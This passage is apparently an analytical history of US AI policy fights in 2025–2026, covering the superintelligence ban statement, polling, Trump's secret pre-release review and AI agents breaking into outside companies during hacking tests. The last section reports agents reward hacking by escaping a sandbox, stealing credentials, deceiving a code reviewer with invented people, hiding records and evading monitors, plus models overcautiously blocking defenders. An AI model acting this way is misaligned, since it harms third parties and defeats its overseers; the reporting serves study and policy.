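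Some companies have offered to pay, including Microsoft, which promised in January 2026 to ask utilities for rates high enough to cover the full cost of serving its data centres, and to replenish more water than it uses. Like the safety promises of 2023, this is voluntary, but electricity regulators could easily make such rates compulsory, which would deal with the problem of bills. Enforcing the existing rules on air permits would deal with cases like Memphis. A national moratorium seems a clumsy answer to either problem, since it would also stop a data centre with its own clean power in a place that wants the tax revenue.

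A moratorium on building data centres makes more sense as a way to slow AI down. Senator Bernie Sanders called for one in mid-December 2025, partly to give lawmakers time to catch up with the technology. The neighbours' complaints apply to any large data centre, whether it trains a frontier model, answers ChatGPT users' questions or stores photographs. Only the first two uses have much to do with frontier AI, and a halt to American construction would constrain them within a few years unless the companies built elsewhere.

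## Calls to ban superintelligence and to require approval before release, October 2025 to September 2026

A halt to data centre construction would slow frontier AI only indirectly and after some years. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2023 pause letter, called for a more direct measure, a ban on superintelligence. In May 2026 more than 60 allies of President Trump asked him to have the government test and approve powerful models before release. Trump set up a voluntary review instead, and his officials kept its rules secret. By September many groups that wanted the government to oversee AI were also demanding checks on how it did so.

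### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until most scientists agree that companies can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the plan has "strong public buy-in". A preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

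The pause letter set a minimum length for the pause and a threshold for the models it covered, while the extinction statement of May 2023 contained no request for action. The new statement falls between the two because it proposes a prohibition but would let companies keep training better models that stop short of superintelligence. Stuart Russell, who signed it, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The statement does use the word "prohibition", so his reading is generous, although the ban could end.

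The signatories were much more politically varied than those of 2023. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, by the Future of Life Institute's press officer (Hardin, 2026), lists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton alongside Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, an AI adviser to the Pope, and Prince Harry. The Center for AI Safety counted more than 50,000 signatures soon after the launch. The statement's website has shown 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition, and the institute elsewhere gives 134,015, probably a later count.

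Neither condition for lifting the ban comes with a test. The ban would be permanent if a few dissenting experts could block a consensus, but it might not last long if the companies' own scientists could supply one. "Buy-in" could mean a poll, a vote in Congress or something worldwide. Requiring it is also unusual, since regulators normally assess whether a product is safe and leave its popularity to the market. The institute's reason is that even a superintelligence that did exactly what its owners wanted could leave everyone else without work or political influence.

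Dean Ball, who had helped to write Trump's AI Action Plan, made the best-known objection to the statement. The essay *New statement calls for not building superintelligence* recounts the exchange. Ball argued that a ban in one country would only let another build superintelligence first, so the ban would have to be global. He said enforcing it would take a "global organization with essentially unchecked power", which might be worse than the danger it was meant to prevent. He thought people could sign the statement comfortably only because it left this out. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, agreed and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter.

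Krishnan's version is hard to follow because he also doubted that even human-level AI would arrive soon. If he was right, a ban on superintelligence would not have stopped anything for years.

Ball's version of the objection is more serious. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that reformers had called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". The blogger Scott Alexander also defended agreeing on the aim before working out the policy, and asked why the world body Ball feared would be worse than doing nothing. These are good answers to the complaint about vagueness, but they are weaker on enforcement. A country that tolerated child labour mostly harmed its own children, whereas one country that built an uncontrollable superintelligence could harm everybody. Still, "unchecked power" exaggerates what enforcement would need. International inspectors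 check nuclear sites without governing the countries they visit, although they failed to stop North Korea from building a bomb.

Ball also had a narrower objection to the phrase "until proven safe", because he could not see how research would continue. He said he would have kept quiet if the statement had simply said "never". Scientists would need evidence to agree that a superintelligence is controllable, and the most convincing evidence would come from systems very close to one. Supporters can answer that researchers may test their methods on weaker systems, but those methods might fail on stronger ones.

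One reader of the essay, who had signed the statement, thought the ban should begin earlier, at AI that only matches human ability. Such a system can run around the clock, and its owner could make it superhuman by adding hardware. A company might then build superintelligence without any single decision to do so, and the statement sets no measurable threshold, such as an amount of computation, that would let the company know it was about to.

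### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published on 4 March, repeats the demand for a ban as one of its 33 principles. A coalition drafted it at several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans, according to *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026).

Several of the principles would affect companies long before superintelligence. Operators would have to be able to shut powerful systems down promptly. Systems designed to copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously or resist shutdown would be banned. Highly autonomous systems would need an independent "pre-development review" if it was not obvious that people could control them. The reviewers could forbid a company from building the system at all, which goes further than requiring approval before release. Developers would be liable for defects and inadequate safety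 controls, and executives could face criminal penalties if their systems caused a catastrophe. Chatbots would be tested before release, "like drugs", to see whether they increase suicidal thoughts.

People worried about AI's present harms and people worried about extinction had quarrelled in public in 2023, but both camps signed this time. The signatories included Encode, the Future of Life Institute, Public Citizen, the American Federation of Teachers, the child safety group Heat Initiative and Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute. Agreement was easier because the document included everyone's demands, so nobody had to say which they would give up first.

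Some supporters had reservations. The AFL-CIO's technology institute backed only "the spirit" of the principles. In a separate statement, it asked for stronger bargaining rights and warned against accepting AI adoption as inevitable. The Project Liberty Institute said the provisions on liability and competition would need more work before they could become policy.

By November 2026 the declaration's website listed 313 organisations and 908 individuals. The number of organisations deserves little weight, because the list repeats some names and includes a travel website, an online marketing firm and a Norwegian secondary school. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and went on to run Microsoft's AI division, also signed, though his signature does not commit Microsoft.

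### Conservatives, churches and the Humans First letter

Evangelical leaders and teachers' unions seldom endorse the same political programme, but they shared the complaint in the declaration's preamble about a "race to replace" people, first as creators, counsellors, caregivers and companions, and then in most jobs. Unions had long worried about job losses, while religious and conservative groups were at least as concerned about AI replacing caregivers and companions.

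Johnnie Moore, who leads the Congress of Christian Leaders, called the creation of superintelligent machines "unacceptably dangerous and immoral". He also considered it unnecessary, since narrower tools could cure diseases. Walter Kim of the National Association of Evangelicals took a milder position, emphasising AI's potential to relieve suffering but fearing that a race without "morally informed parameters" would squander it. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies accused Silicon Valley and the federal government of "a transhumanist project to supplant the human person and our families". (Transhumanists want to use technology to take people beyond their biological limits.) Kahn (2026) notes in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that many Christians worry about worship as well as safety, because they see AI as a kind of "false god".

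*How President Trump Can Ensure AI Serves Families and Communities*, by Toscano's colleague Cochrane (2026), proposed a presidential commission on AI and the family to address these concerns. The commission's advice would help the government test models for flattery and manipulation as well as for threats to national security. Companies that wanted federal contracts would have to accept the tests. Trump could have done much of this without Congress, since a president has wide control over the terms on which agencies buy software.

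In May 2026 Humans First, the conservative group that Amy Kremer had taken over a month earlier, wrote to Trump asking for "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of any potentially dangerous frontier model before its release. Axios' *Scoop* first reported the letter, which more than 60 people had signed, including Bannon and Kremer. They wrote that powerful AI could already or would soon help people design biological weapons, break into critical infrastructure or manipulate financial markets. They argued that it therefore deserved the same care as nuclear materials, which are "strictly controlled", and aircraft, which "undergo rigorous certification", according to the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026).

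The nuclear comparison fits badly because enriched uranium is rare, heavy and countable by inspectors, while a trained model is a set of files that a thief can copy without anything going missing. Training chips would be a better parallel, but the signatories asked for control over releases.

Aircraft certification is closer to what they wanted. A manufacturer has to show the Federal Aviation Administration that a new design meets published standards before airlines can carry passengers in it. Those standards draw on decades of crash investigations, and nobody has anything comparable for AI. The letter did not say what a model would have to do to pass. Aviation also shows the danger of regulators depending on the companies they regulate. The agency left much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, and two crashes then killed 346 people. The government's AI testing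 centre, in the Commerce Department, is much weaker than the aviation agency. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

### What the polls measured

Campaigners for these measures claim overwhelming public support, based mostly on polls they paid for. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports the survey that the Future of Life Institute released with its superintelligence statement. The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) reports likely voters' views on the declaration's principles. Two more polls came out within days of the Humans First letter.

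| Sponsor | Sample | What people were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, through Bryson Gillette | 2,000 adults, 29 September to 5 October 2025; margin of error 2.2 points | How superhuman AI should be developed, with options from "never" to "as quickly as possible" | 64% said never, or only once it is proven safe and controllable |
| Future of Life Institute | 1,004 likely voters, 19 to 20 February 2026; margin of error 4.7 points | Whether to prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | 69% agreed, 9% disagreed |
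| Future of Life Institute | The same voters | Which of two visions they preferred: humans in charge, with strong protections, or fast progress without heavy rules | 80% chose the first, 10% the second |
| Future of Life Institute | Republican voters, May 2026; Kahn gives no number | Whether the government should test models before release, and be able to block those that threaten national security | 79% for testing, 87% for blocking |
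| Institute for Family Studies | Americans, May 2026; Cochrane gives no number or exact wording | Whether safety testing should be mandatory | 82% in favour, and 90% of Trump voters |

Tegmark announced the first poll by claiming that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He counted everyone who had not chosen "as quickly as possible". But 16 percent were content for companies to develop superhuman AI through normal business processes or faster, and another 16 percent took a position in between. The 64 percent is a fairer summary, although fewer than half of that group (30 percent of the sample) wanted a permanent ban.

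Before asking respondents about superhuman AI, Bryson Gillette told them that supporters expected enormous benefits and critics warned of extreme risks, which is balanced enough. It also told them that many researchers thought the step from expert-level to superhuman AI might take only months or weeks, which probably made some people more cautious.

Respondents also tended to agree with whatever approach they were offered. The three most popular were slow and heavily regulated development, regulation like that for medicines, and regulation like that for software, although software faces almost no checks before release. Respondents who worked in AI favoured heavy regulation most, but 52 percent of them also supported unrestricted development. These answers show that respondents wanted some kind of rules but did not have much of a view on which kind.

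The firm found that people who scored higher on the quiz about AI's current abilities were more worried. Among high scorers, 79 percent thought possible extinction was a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48 percent of low scorers. The quiz itself may partly explain this gap. It counted as correct the statements that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, which people who already feared AI were more likely to believe.

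The 80 percent in the February poll is the least informative figure in the table. The first vision combined human control with privacy, protection for children and corporate accountability, so a parent who cared only about chatbots would have chosen it. The question on superintelligence is better, but it mentioned no drawbacks, and in the earlier survey 59 percent considered competition with other countries a good reason to build superhuman AI.

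Independent pollsters have found similar unease. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), seven in ten Americans expected AI to cut jobs, and a growing number thought it did more harm than good in their daily lives. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) cites an earlier Quinnipiac poll in which 69 percent said the government was doing too little to regulate AI. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) describes public opinion as mixed. It therefore seems well established that Americans want more regulation, but the evidence that they support a ban or government approval comes mainly from the campaigners' own surveys.

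It is also unclear how much voters care. Lau and colleagues report that in an NBC exit poll in November 2026, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Other accounts of the same election found that voters did not rank AI among the deciding issues. Both findings can be true, because people asked about one subject often call it important and then leave it off a list of priorities. The NBC question also included data centres, which many voters associate with their electricity bills.

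### The cancelled signing and the June order

The Humans First letter arrived in the week that Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI. That spring Anthropic had restricted access to its Mythos model, which was so good at finding security flaws that the company feared hackers might misuse it. Officials then spent weeks negotiating an order under which companies could volunteer their most advanced models for government testing up to 90 days before release. Kahn reports that Anthropic and OpenAI indicated support.

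Trump called off the ceremony on 21 May, when technology executives were already travelling to Washington for it. "I didn't like certain aspects of it," he told reporters, adding that he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. David Sacks, his AI adviser until March, had telephoned that day to object, and Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had made similar calls. Sacks reportedly argued that voluntary testing would become licensing in practice, and that a later president could easily make it compulsory. Musk's company xAI had already agreed to give the government early access to its models, so he presumably objected more to the formal scheme than to the testing.

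The administration was divided. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, had suggested a system like the one for approving new drugs, and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had publicly rebuked him. The Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies each wanted to be in charge of testing.

On 2 June, Trump signed an order that *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes as nearly identical to the one he had postponed. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) identifies two notable changes: the government would get up to 30 days with a model instead of 90 (some in the industry had wanted 14), and the Commerce Secretary gained a formal advisory role.

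The 30 days come before a company shares the model with "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The company and the government choose these partners together, and the partners can use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before its wider release. The White House limited the scheme to models with advanced hacking abilities, so it does not cover the risks of biological weapons and market manipulation named in the Humans First letter, or the harms to families that concerned Cochrane. Bannon and the other signatories got testing for one of the dangers they named, but the testing is not compulsory and release does not require approval.

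Sacks's prediction came true within ten days, though by another route. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's newest models off the market. The clause against mandatory licensing in Trump's order did not prevent this, because it says only that the order's own section on frontier models creates no power to require licensing, and the department relied on a different law. The department gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), and at first allowed Mythos 5 back only for partners that government agencies had chosen. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI privately agreed in late June to limit its most advanced models to customers whom the government had vetted.

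A company that has watched this happen to a competitor will think hard before declining a voluntary review. De Mooy (2026) suspects in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the laboratories complied because resisting would have harmed them more. By October, Conner (2026) was calling the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. In practice, Humans First had got much of the government control it wanted, but without the law or public standards that aircraft certification has.

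### The rules nobody outside could read

In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026), published two weeks after Trump signed the order, AI policy researcher Merve Hickok objected that an intelligence agency would judge models against a classified benchmark and help decide who got early access to them, without having to give Congress even an unclassified summary.

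De Mooy thought review before release reasonable in principle. She also accepted that there are good reasons to keep the tests secret, since a published list of the attacks the government can detect would help attackers. But she pointed out that export-control rules have long combined secret assessments with public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, so that a company can tell whether the rules apply to it. She wanted the same combination for AI, with fixed time limits.

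On 3 August the White House announced that the framework was complete and declined to publish it. An official said the government would not "broadcast" things to everyone merely because they were unclassified. On 7 August Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act. It sued four agencies on 1 September.

Protect Democracy asked for the framework's text, the terms of participation, the participants' names and the legal basis, but not the classified benchmarks. It argued that Congress cannot oversee a programme it has not seen, that courts cannot review decisions they cannot identify, and that a company left off the list of partners cannot find out why. Independent safety researchers can't tell whether the government tests for the failures they study. The group's *Uncovering the Trump administration's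 secret rules for AI model release* (2026) says that frontier models should undergo rigorous testing, but that this administration has a record of retaliating against AI companies and has not earned blind trust.

The opportunity for favouritism is real. A bank that receives a powerful model a month early can repair its systems while its competitors remain exposed, and a laboratory whose review finishes quickly can launch first. The complaint does not prove favouritism, and could hardly do so without the documents.

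On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the Center for Democracy & Technology and 26 other groups sent Trump a letter asking him to publish the framework. The signatories included Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, which had asked Congress in January to override state AI laws, and Demand Progress and Public Citizen, which had spent more than a year defending those laws. The groups accepted that officials might have to withhold some passages, but argued that rules known only to the largest companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source laboratories and encourage regulatory capture. They also said Congress needed to see the framework before writing its own law.

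The White House defended itself by saying that national security tests could contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. That justifies withholding the tests, but the plaintiffs had not requested them.

Protect Democracy narrowed its request in mid-September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government refused the whole request on 30 October, despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September. Officials had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and said they could not release any part of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index they supplied. It lists the seven-page framework and 28 messages telling laboratories which partners may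 have early access. The government says it derived the partners' names from the companies' confidential customer lists. The only record listed on the legal basis was a draft executive order, dated three days after the cancelled signing.

The customer lists are plausibly a trade secret, but the case for withholding the whole framework is weaker. One of the exemptions the government claimed for it covers properly classified material. Yet an official had earlier defended the secrecy by saying that unclassified things need not be broadcast, which suggested that the framework was not classified. No court had ruled on the exemptions by early November.

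The public was also learning less from the government's testers. The Associated Press found that the Commerce Department's testing centre had stopped publishing its assessments of models, had no permanent director, and had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. Some people thought being closer to the president might bring the centre money and influence. Critics feared officials would soften its findings to please the industry.

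### Anthropic and the Department of War

The background to Protect Democracy's distrust was a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense. Early in 2026 the department wanted Anthropic to drop its restrictions on using Claude models in lethal autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and the department designated it a "supply chain risk". The company sued in March. A judge has found the blacklisting unlawful, according to TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale, test segreti di Trump in tribunale*, though Anthropic's request for a final judgment was still pending in June.

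This case was uncomfortable for anyone who wants the government to approve models, because the government was the party asking for fewer limits. Tegmark argued that neither side should decide the limits and wanted Congress to write them into law. He said in February that basic rights "must not be at the mercy of a company's internal policy".

On 24 June, five human rights and technology groups, including Access Now and the Center for Constitutional Rights, filed a brief in support of neither party, arguing that both sides were ignoring limits already in the law. Tech Justice Law's *Tech and Human Rights Groups File Amicus Brief* (2026) summarises the filing. International humanitarian law requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and forbids attacks that would cause excessive harm to civilians. American law makes serious violations a crime, and the groups argued that this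 law binds Anthropic and its executives as well as the military.

They also thought that Anthropic's restriction missed most of the problem, because it concerned fully autonomous weapons, while the systems already in use recommend targets for people to approve. The software produces these recommendations very quickly from terabytes of data, more than anyone could read. An officer who received 300 of them in an eight-hour shift would have 96 seconds for each, which might be enough to notice an obvious mistake but not to check the evidence. The software would in effect be choosing the targets, even though a person formally approved them.

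The groups said that American strikes in Iran had followed this pattern and appeared to violate the law. The speed of the strikes is better evidence of the pattern than of a violation, because proving a violation requires showing what the attackers knew about a particular target. The court may never decide that question, since the case is about how the department treated a supplier. But the argument about human review would apply equally if Anthropic won and kept its restriction.

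## July to September 2026: AI systems break into outside companies, and the groups respond

Trump's voluntary review takes place shortly before a company releases a model, and the compulsory approval that Humans First wanted would too. In July 2026, however, a model that OpenAI never meant to release broke into another company's systems during a test. Anthropic, Meta, Google and a British government institute then disclosed that AI systems had attacked real organisations in other tests. Safety groups, which had warned since 2023 that developers might lose control of their AI systems, asked the president and Congress to investigate.

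### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure. The company did not yet know whose system it was. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible.

OpenAI explains in its technical report on the incident that it was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find security flaws in software and write working attacks on them. The company uses such tests to decide which safeguards a model needs. It switches off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the most a model can do, and relies on a sandbox (a computing environment sealed off from the internet) to keep the attempts harmless. GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype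 took the test as agents, working through many steps without a person directing them.

Some of the tasks were impossible as OpenAI had set them, and the agents went looking for the answers. They escaped the sandbox through a previously unknown flaw in software that served it. They then combined leaked credentials with flaws in Hugging Face's systems to break into the company, where they expected to find the solutions. Researchers call this kind of cheating, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its developers intended, *reward hacking*. OpenAI found that the models had sometimes cheated successfully during training. The training process rewarded this, which made them more likely to cheat again.

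| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in earlier runs reach the internet, and an internal team at OpenAI sees signs of it |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace it to ExploitGym and advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | After a second alert, staff find that agents have taken administrator control of an internal software service, and take it offline |
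| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the prototype |

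An alert exposed the agents eleven days after they got back on the internet. OpenAI linked them to the break-in at Hugging Face a week after it ended, by which time Hugging Face had detected the intruder and shut it out.

Human error contributed to the delay at least as much as software did. In June, staff saw that agents were leaving each other messages on the internal service and using it to move around the network, but let the run continue. In July, they found a much more serious compromise, made repairs, and restarted the tests two days later. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood what the messages meant. It concedes that some early signals could have led it to act sooner.

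The agents copied credentials and some internal data from Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models and datasets. The agents also gained limited access to a few other services. At the cloud company Modal, they took over an application that a customer had left unprotected, but Modal's own platform stayed secure. An intruder who wanted to do harm could have done much more damage with the same access.

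### Anthropic, Meta, Google and a British test

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. It found three more break-ins, which it disclosed on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Neither Anthropic nor the two victims it had reached had noticed the break-ins at the time. Further disclosures followed until mid-September.

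| Disclosed | Model | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July | Anthropic's Opus 4.7 | Broke into a company that shared a name with its fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | It continued after recognising that the company was real |
| 30 July | Anthropic's Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 real systems ran, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's systems | The software repository removed the program after about an hour |
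| 30 July | An Anthropic research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | It stopped when it concluded that the target was real |
| 4 August | Mostly Mythos 5, in British government tests | Tried to slip malicious code into a public software project | A human reviewer refused the code, and the testers shut the runs down |
| 5 August | Meta's Muse Spark | Broke into another company | Meta promised a full account |
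| September | An early version of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems in January, after failing to abort its task | Anthropic found it in a second search |
| 18 September | Google's Gemini | Entered three companies' systems in May with guessed or leaked passwords | It stopped each time |

The testing firm Irregular was a contractor in all the Anthropic, Meta and Google cases. The models were supposed to have no internet access, but an error had left the connection open. The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (2026) reports that Irregular said the Meta case involved no "sandbox escape". The other cases did not involve one either. Much of the problem comes from the same mistake, so the number of companies involved makes it look more widespread than it was. How the models behaved once they were online is more informative.

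In July Anthropic treated its incidents mainly as operational failures, because its prompts had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. In September, after a closer study, the company revised that judgement and described two faults in the models themselves: recklessness, a willingness to do harm in order to finish a task, and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it carry on.

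Mythos 5 showed both most clearly. Early in the run, it wrote that publishing the malicious program on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet it could see was simulated, partly because the date was 2026. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model that had stopped by itself continued in most reruns, so its stopping is less reassuring than it first appeared.

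Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases, but models did act deceptively in other tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which the testers had deliberately allowed internet access. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. One agent invented several people and used them to press a volunteer to accept its malicious code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. OpenAI's models had also tried to erase or alter their records to hide their cheating from the grading system, although they described these plans openly in their written reasoning.

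### Loss of control in a narrow sense

OpenAI lost control of its agents in July, if loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developer's intentions and the developer fails to prevent or stop it. In its report, OpenAI calls the episode the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation.

One step in the extinction argument of 2023 was that a capable system would seek money and access whatever its aim. There is now much stronger evidence for this than GPT-4's lie to a hired worker. Agents that were only trying to pass a test stole credentials and gave themselves administrator privileges. Mythos 5 looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which it needed to open an email account.

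The incidents are much weaker evidence for the later steps of the argument, in which a system resists correction and overpowers the people trying to stop it. Anthropic found that its models never pursued a goal beyond the exercise, and OpenAI could shut its agents down once it decided to. Several ordinary defences also worked, including Hugging Face's monitoring and the volunteer who refused the code. But AISI warned that in several cases the margin had been narrow and had depended on people staying alert.

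The tests made bad behaviour much more likely than it would be in ordinary use. The models had instructions to hack something, ran without filters and in some cases faced tasks with no legitimate solution. OpenAI later found that the rate at which its models compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. Anthropic says the filters on its Fable 5 model would have blocked its three main incidents. The break-ins are therefore poor evidence of what a chatbot will do for a customer, but much better evidence of the risk inside laboratories, which run thousands of such tests on models that nobody yet understands well.

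Newer models acted harmfully less often in Anthropic's simulations. In a recreated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted targets, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. A model that attacks outsiders that often is still far from safe. Anthropic cautions that the results may not carry over to real systems.

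Anthropic also checked whether its monitoring would have caught the incidents. A new system that blocks actions as they happen reliably caught them. Another, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it made the same mistake as the model, accepting the model's arguments that everything was simulated.

The cyber risk is partly separate from the risk of models disobeying, because a criminal can use an obedient model to attack a hospital. OpenAI expects attackers to start using groups of agents like its own, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes real attempts to use Claude for hacking. Many of the summer's intrusions relied on weak or leaked passwords, so basic precautions would have stopped them. But nobody knew about the flaw that let OpenAI's agents out.

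Many of the proposed rules rely on checks just before release, which might have missed the prototype that drove the attack because OpenAI never intended to release it. More compulsory testing could even lead to more such incidents unless the law also sets security standards for the tests. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal standards on testing and containment, and for a duty to disclose failures.

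A duty to disclose also has to cover incidents that happen during tests. Since nobody was hurt, OpenAI probably did not have to report the break-in as a loss of control under California's law. On 23 July two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which cites the break-in as an example and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a model's shutdown. But according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require developers to report events only if they happened outside "structured testing", so the break-in would be exempt. A shutdown order would not have helped much either, because OpenAI could stop its agents but did not know it needed to.

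### Letters to the president and to Congress

On 30 July Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 14 other signatories wrote to Trump about the break-in. The signatories included people from Public Citizen, the Future of Life Institute and several AI safety research groups. They called the break-in a "warning shot" and asked the administration to investigate, with the help of independent auditors, how it happened and whether the existing safeguards and reporting arrangements were adequate. The findings would then help the administration turn its June order into clear rules on internal testing, incidents and releases.

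The signatories thanked Trump for the administration's "proactive work" and wrote that OpenAI had "diligently reported" the incident. The praise for OpenAI was premature, because Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in first, and OpenAI's technical report later showed that its staff had missed two chances to prevent it.

A day later Public Citizen sent Congress *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), signed by more than 40 organisations. About a third were environmental groups, including one from Memphis, where residents had fought the pollution from xAI's turbines. Public Citizen held OpenAI responsible because the company had set the agents' objectives, built the test environment and chosen the safeguards, while an outsider suffered the consequences. The groups wanted Congress to investigate the incident, consider binding safeguards and leave states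 free to go further. Public Citizen would also use the summer's incidents in court in November.

Most of the letter's factual claims are accurate. The groups wrote that OpenAI had failed to notice the intrusion for a week, which is about right, or perhaps an underestimate. They said the system had been active outside its test environment for about four days and had carried out thousands of actions. Hugging Face's later reconstruction, *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, covers some 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The groups also specified that the incident had affected a Modal customer's account, while some news reports said that the agents had hacked Modal itself.

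The letter contains one clear mistake. It says that attackers had used Claude the year before in "the GTIG cyber campaign", but GTIG is the Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers. The intended name was almost certainly GTG-1002, the label in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) for a group that Anthropic believed the Chinese state had sponsored. The mistake does not affect the letter's claim that people already use AI in real attacks. But the letter also cites the campaign as evidence that the July break-in was no isolated anomaly, even though the campaign involved people deliberately misusing a model and the July agents did something that nobody had asked for. Better safeguards against criminal customers would not have prevented the July break-in, which happened during OpenAI's own test.

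The groups also overstated the problem when they wrote that companies were building these systems without legally binding standards for safety or transparency. California already required large developers to follow the safety plans they published. The groups could accurately have made the narrower complaint that no American law specified how securely a company must contain a dangerous model while testing it.

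### An alliance and a request for brakes

The industry first responded with the Open Secure AI Alliance, a voluntary group that Nvidia, Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir and dozens of other technology companies announced within days of OpenAI's disclosure. Its supporters could cite Hugging Face's experience. The company first tried to investigate the break-in with leading commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open model that it could run on its own machines. This is a good argument for letting defenders use capable models, but it doesn't show that developers can police themselves.

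Public Citizen objected that a voluntary alliance cannot make anyone join, set uniform standards or punish members that break their commitments. In *AI Cybersecurity Incidents Show Self-Regulation Can’t Work*, J.B. Branch, who runs the group's federal AI policy work, asked for mandatory safety tests, independent audits, incident reports and regulators with the power to remove dangerous systems. Of these measures, audits and incident reports are the most relevant to the July break-in. An auditor might have asked why OpenAI restarted the tests two days after finding a serious compromise.

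In a second response, 1,134 employees of companies that build frontier models published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July, as SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported. The signatories included Dario Amodei and other founders of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI unit. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) posted a copy of the list as *Pacing the Frontier*, with 867 names and 267 anonymous entries.

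The employees were worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of building more capable ones. If each generation helps produce the next, progress could speed up until people no longer have time to test and understand the results. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by the spring the company was already creating training tasks faster than it could check them. The company froze changes for about a month and found faults in more than a tenth of the tasks, including flaws that models could exploit to cheat.

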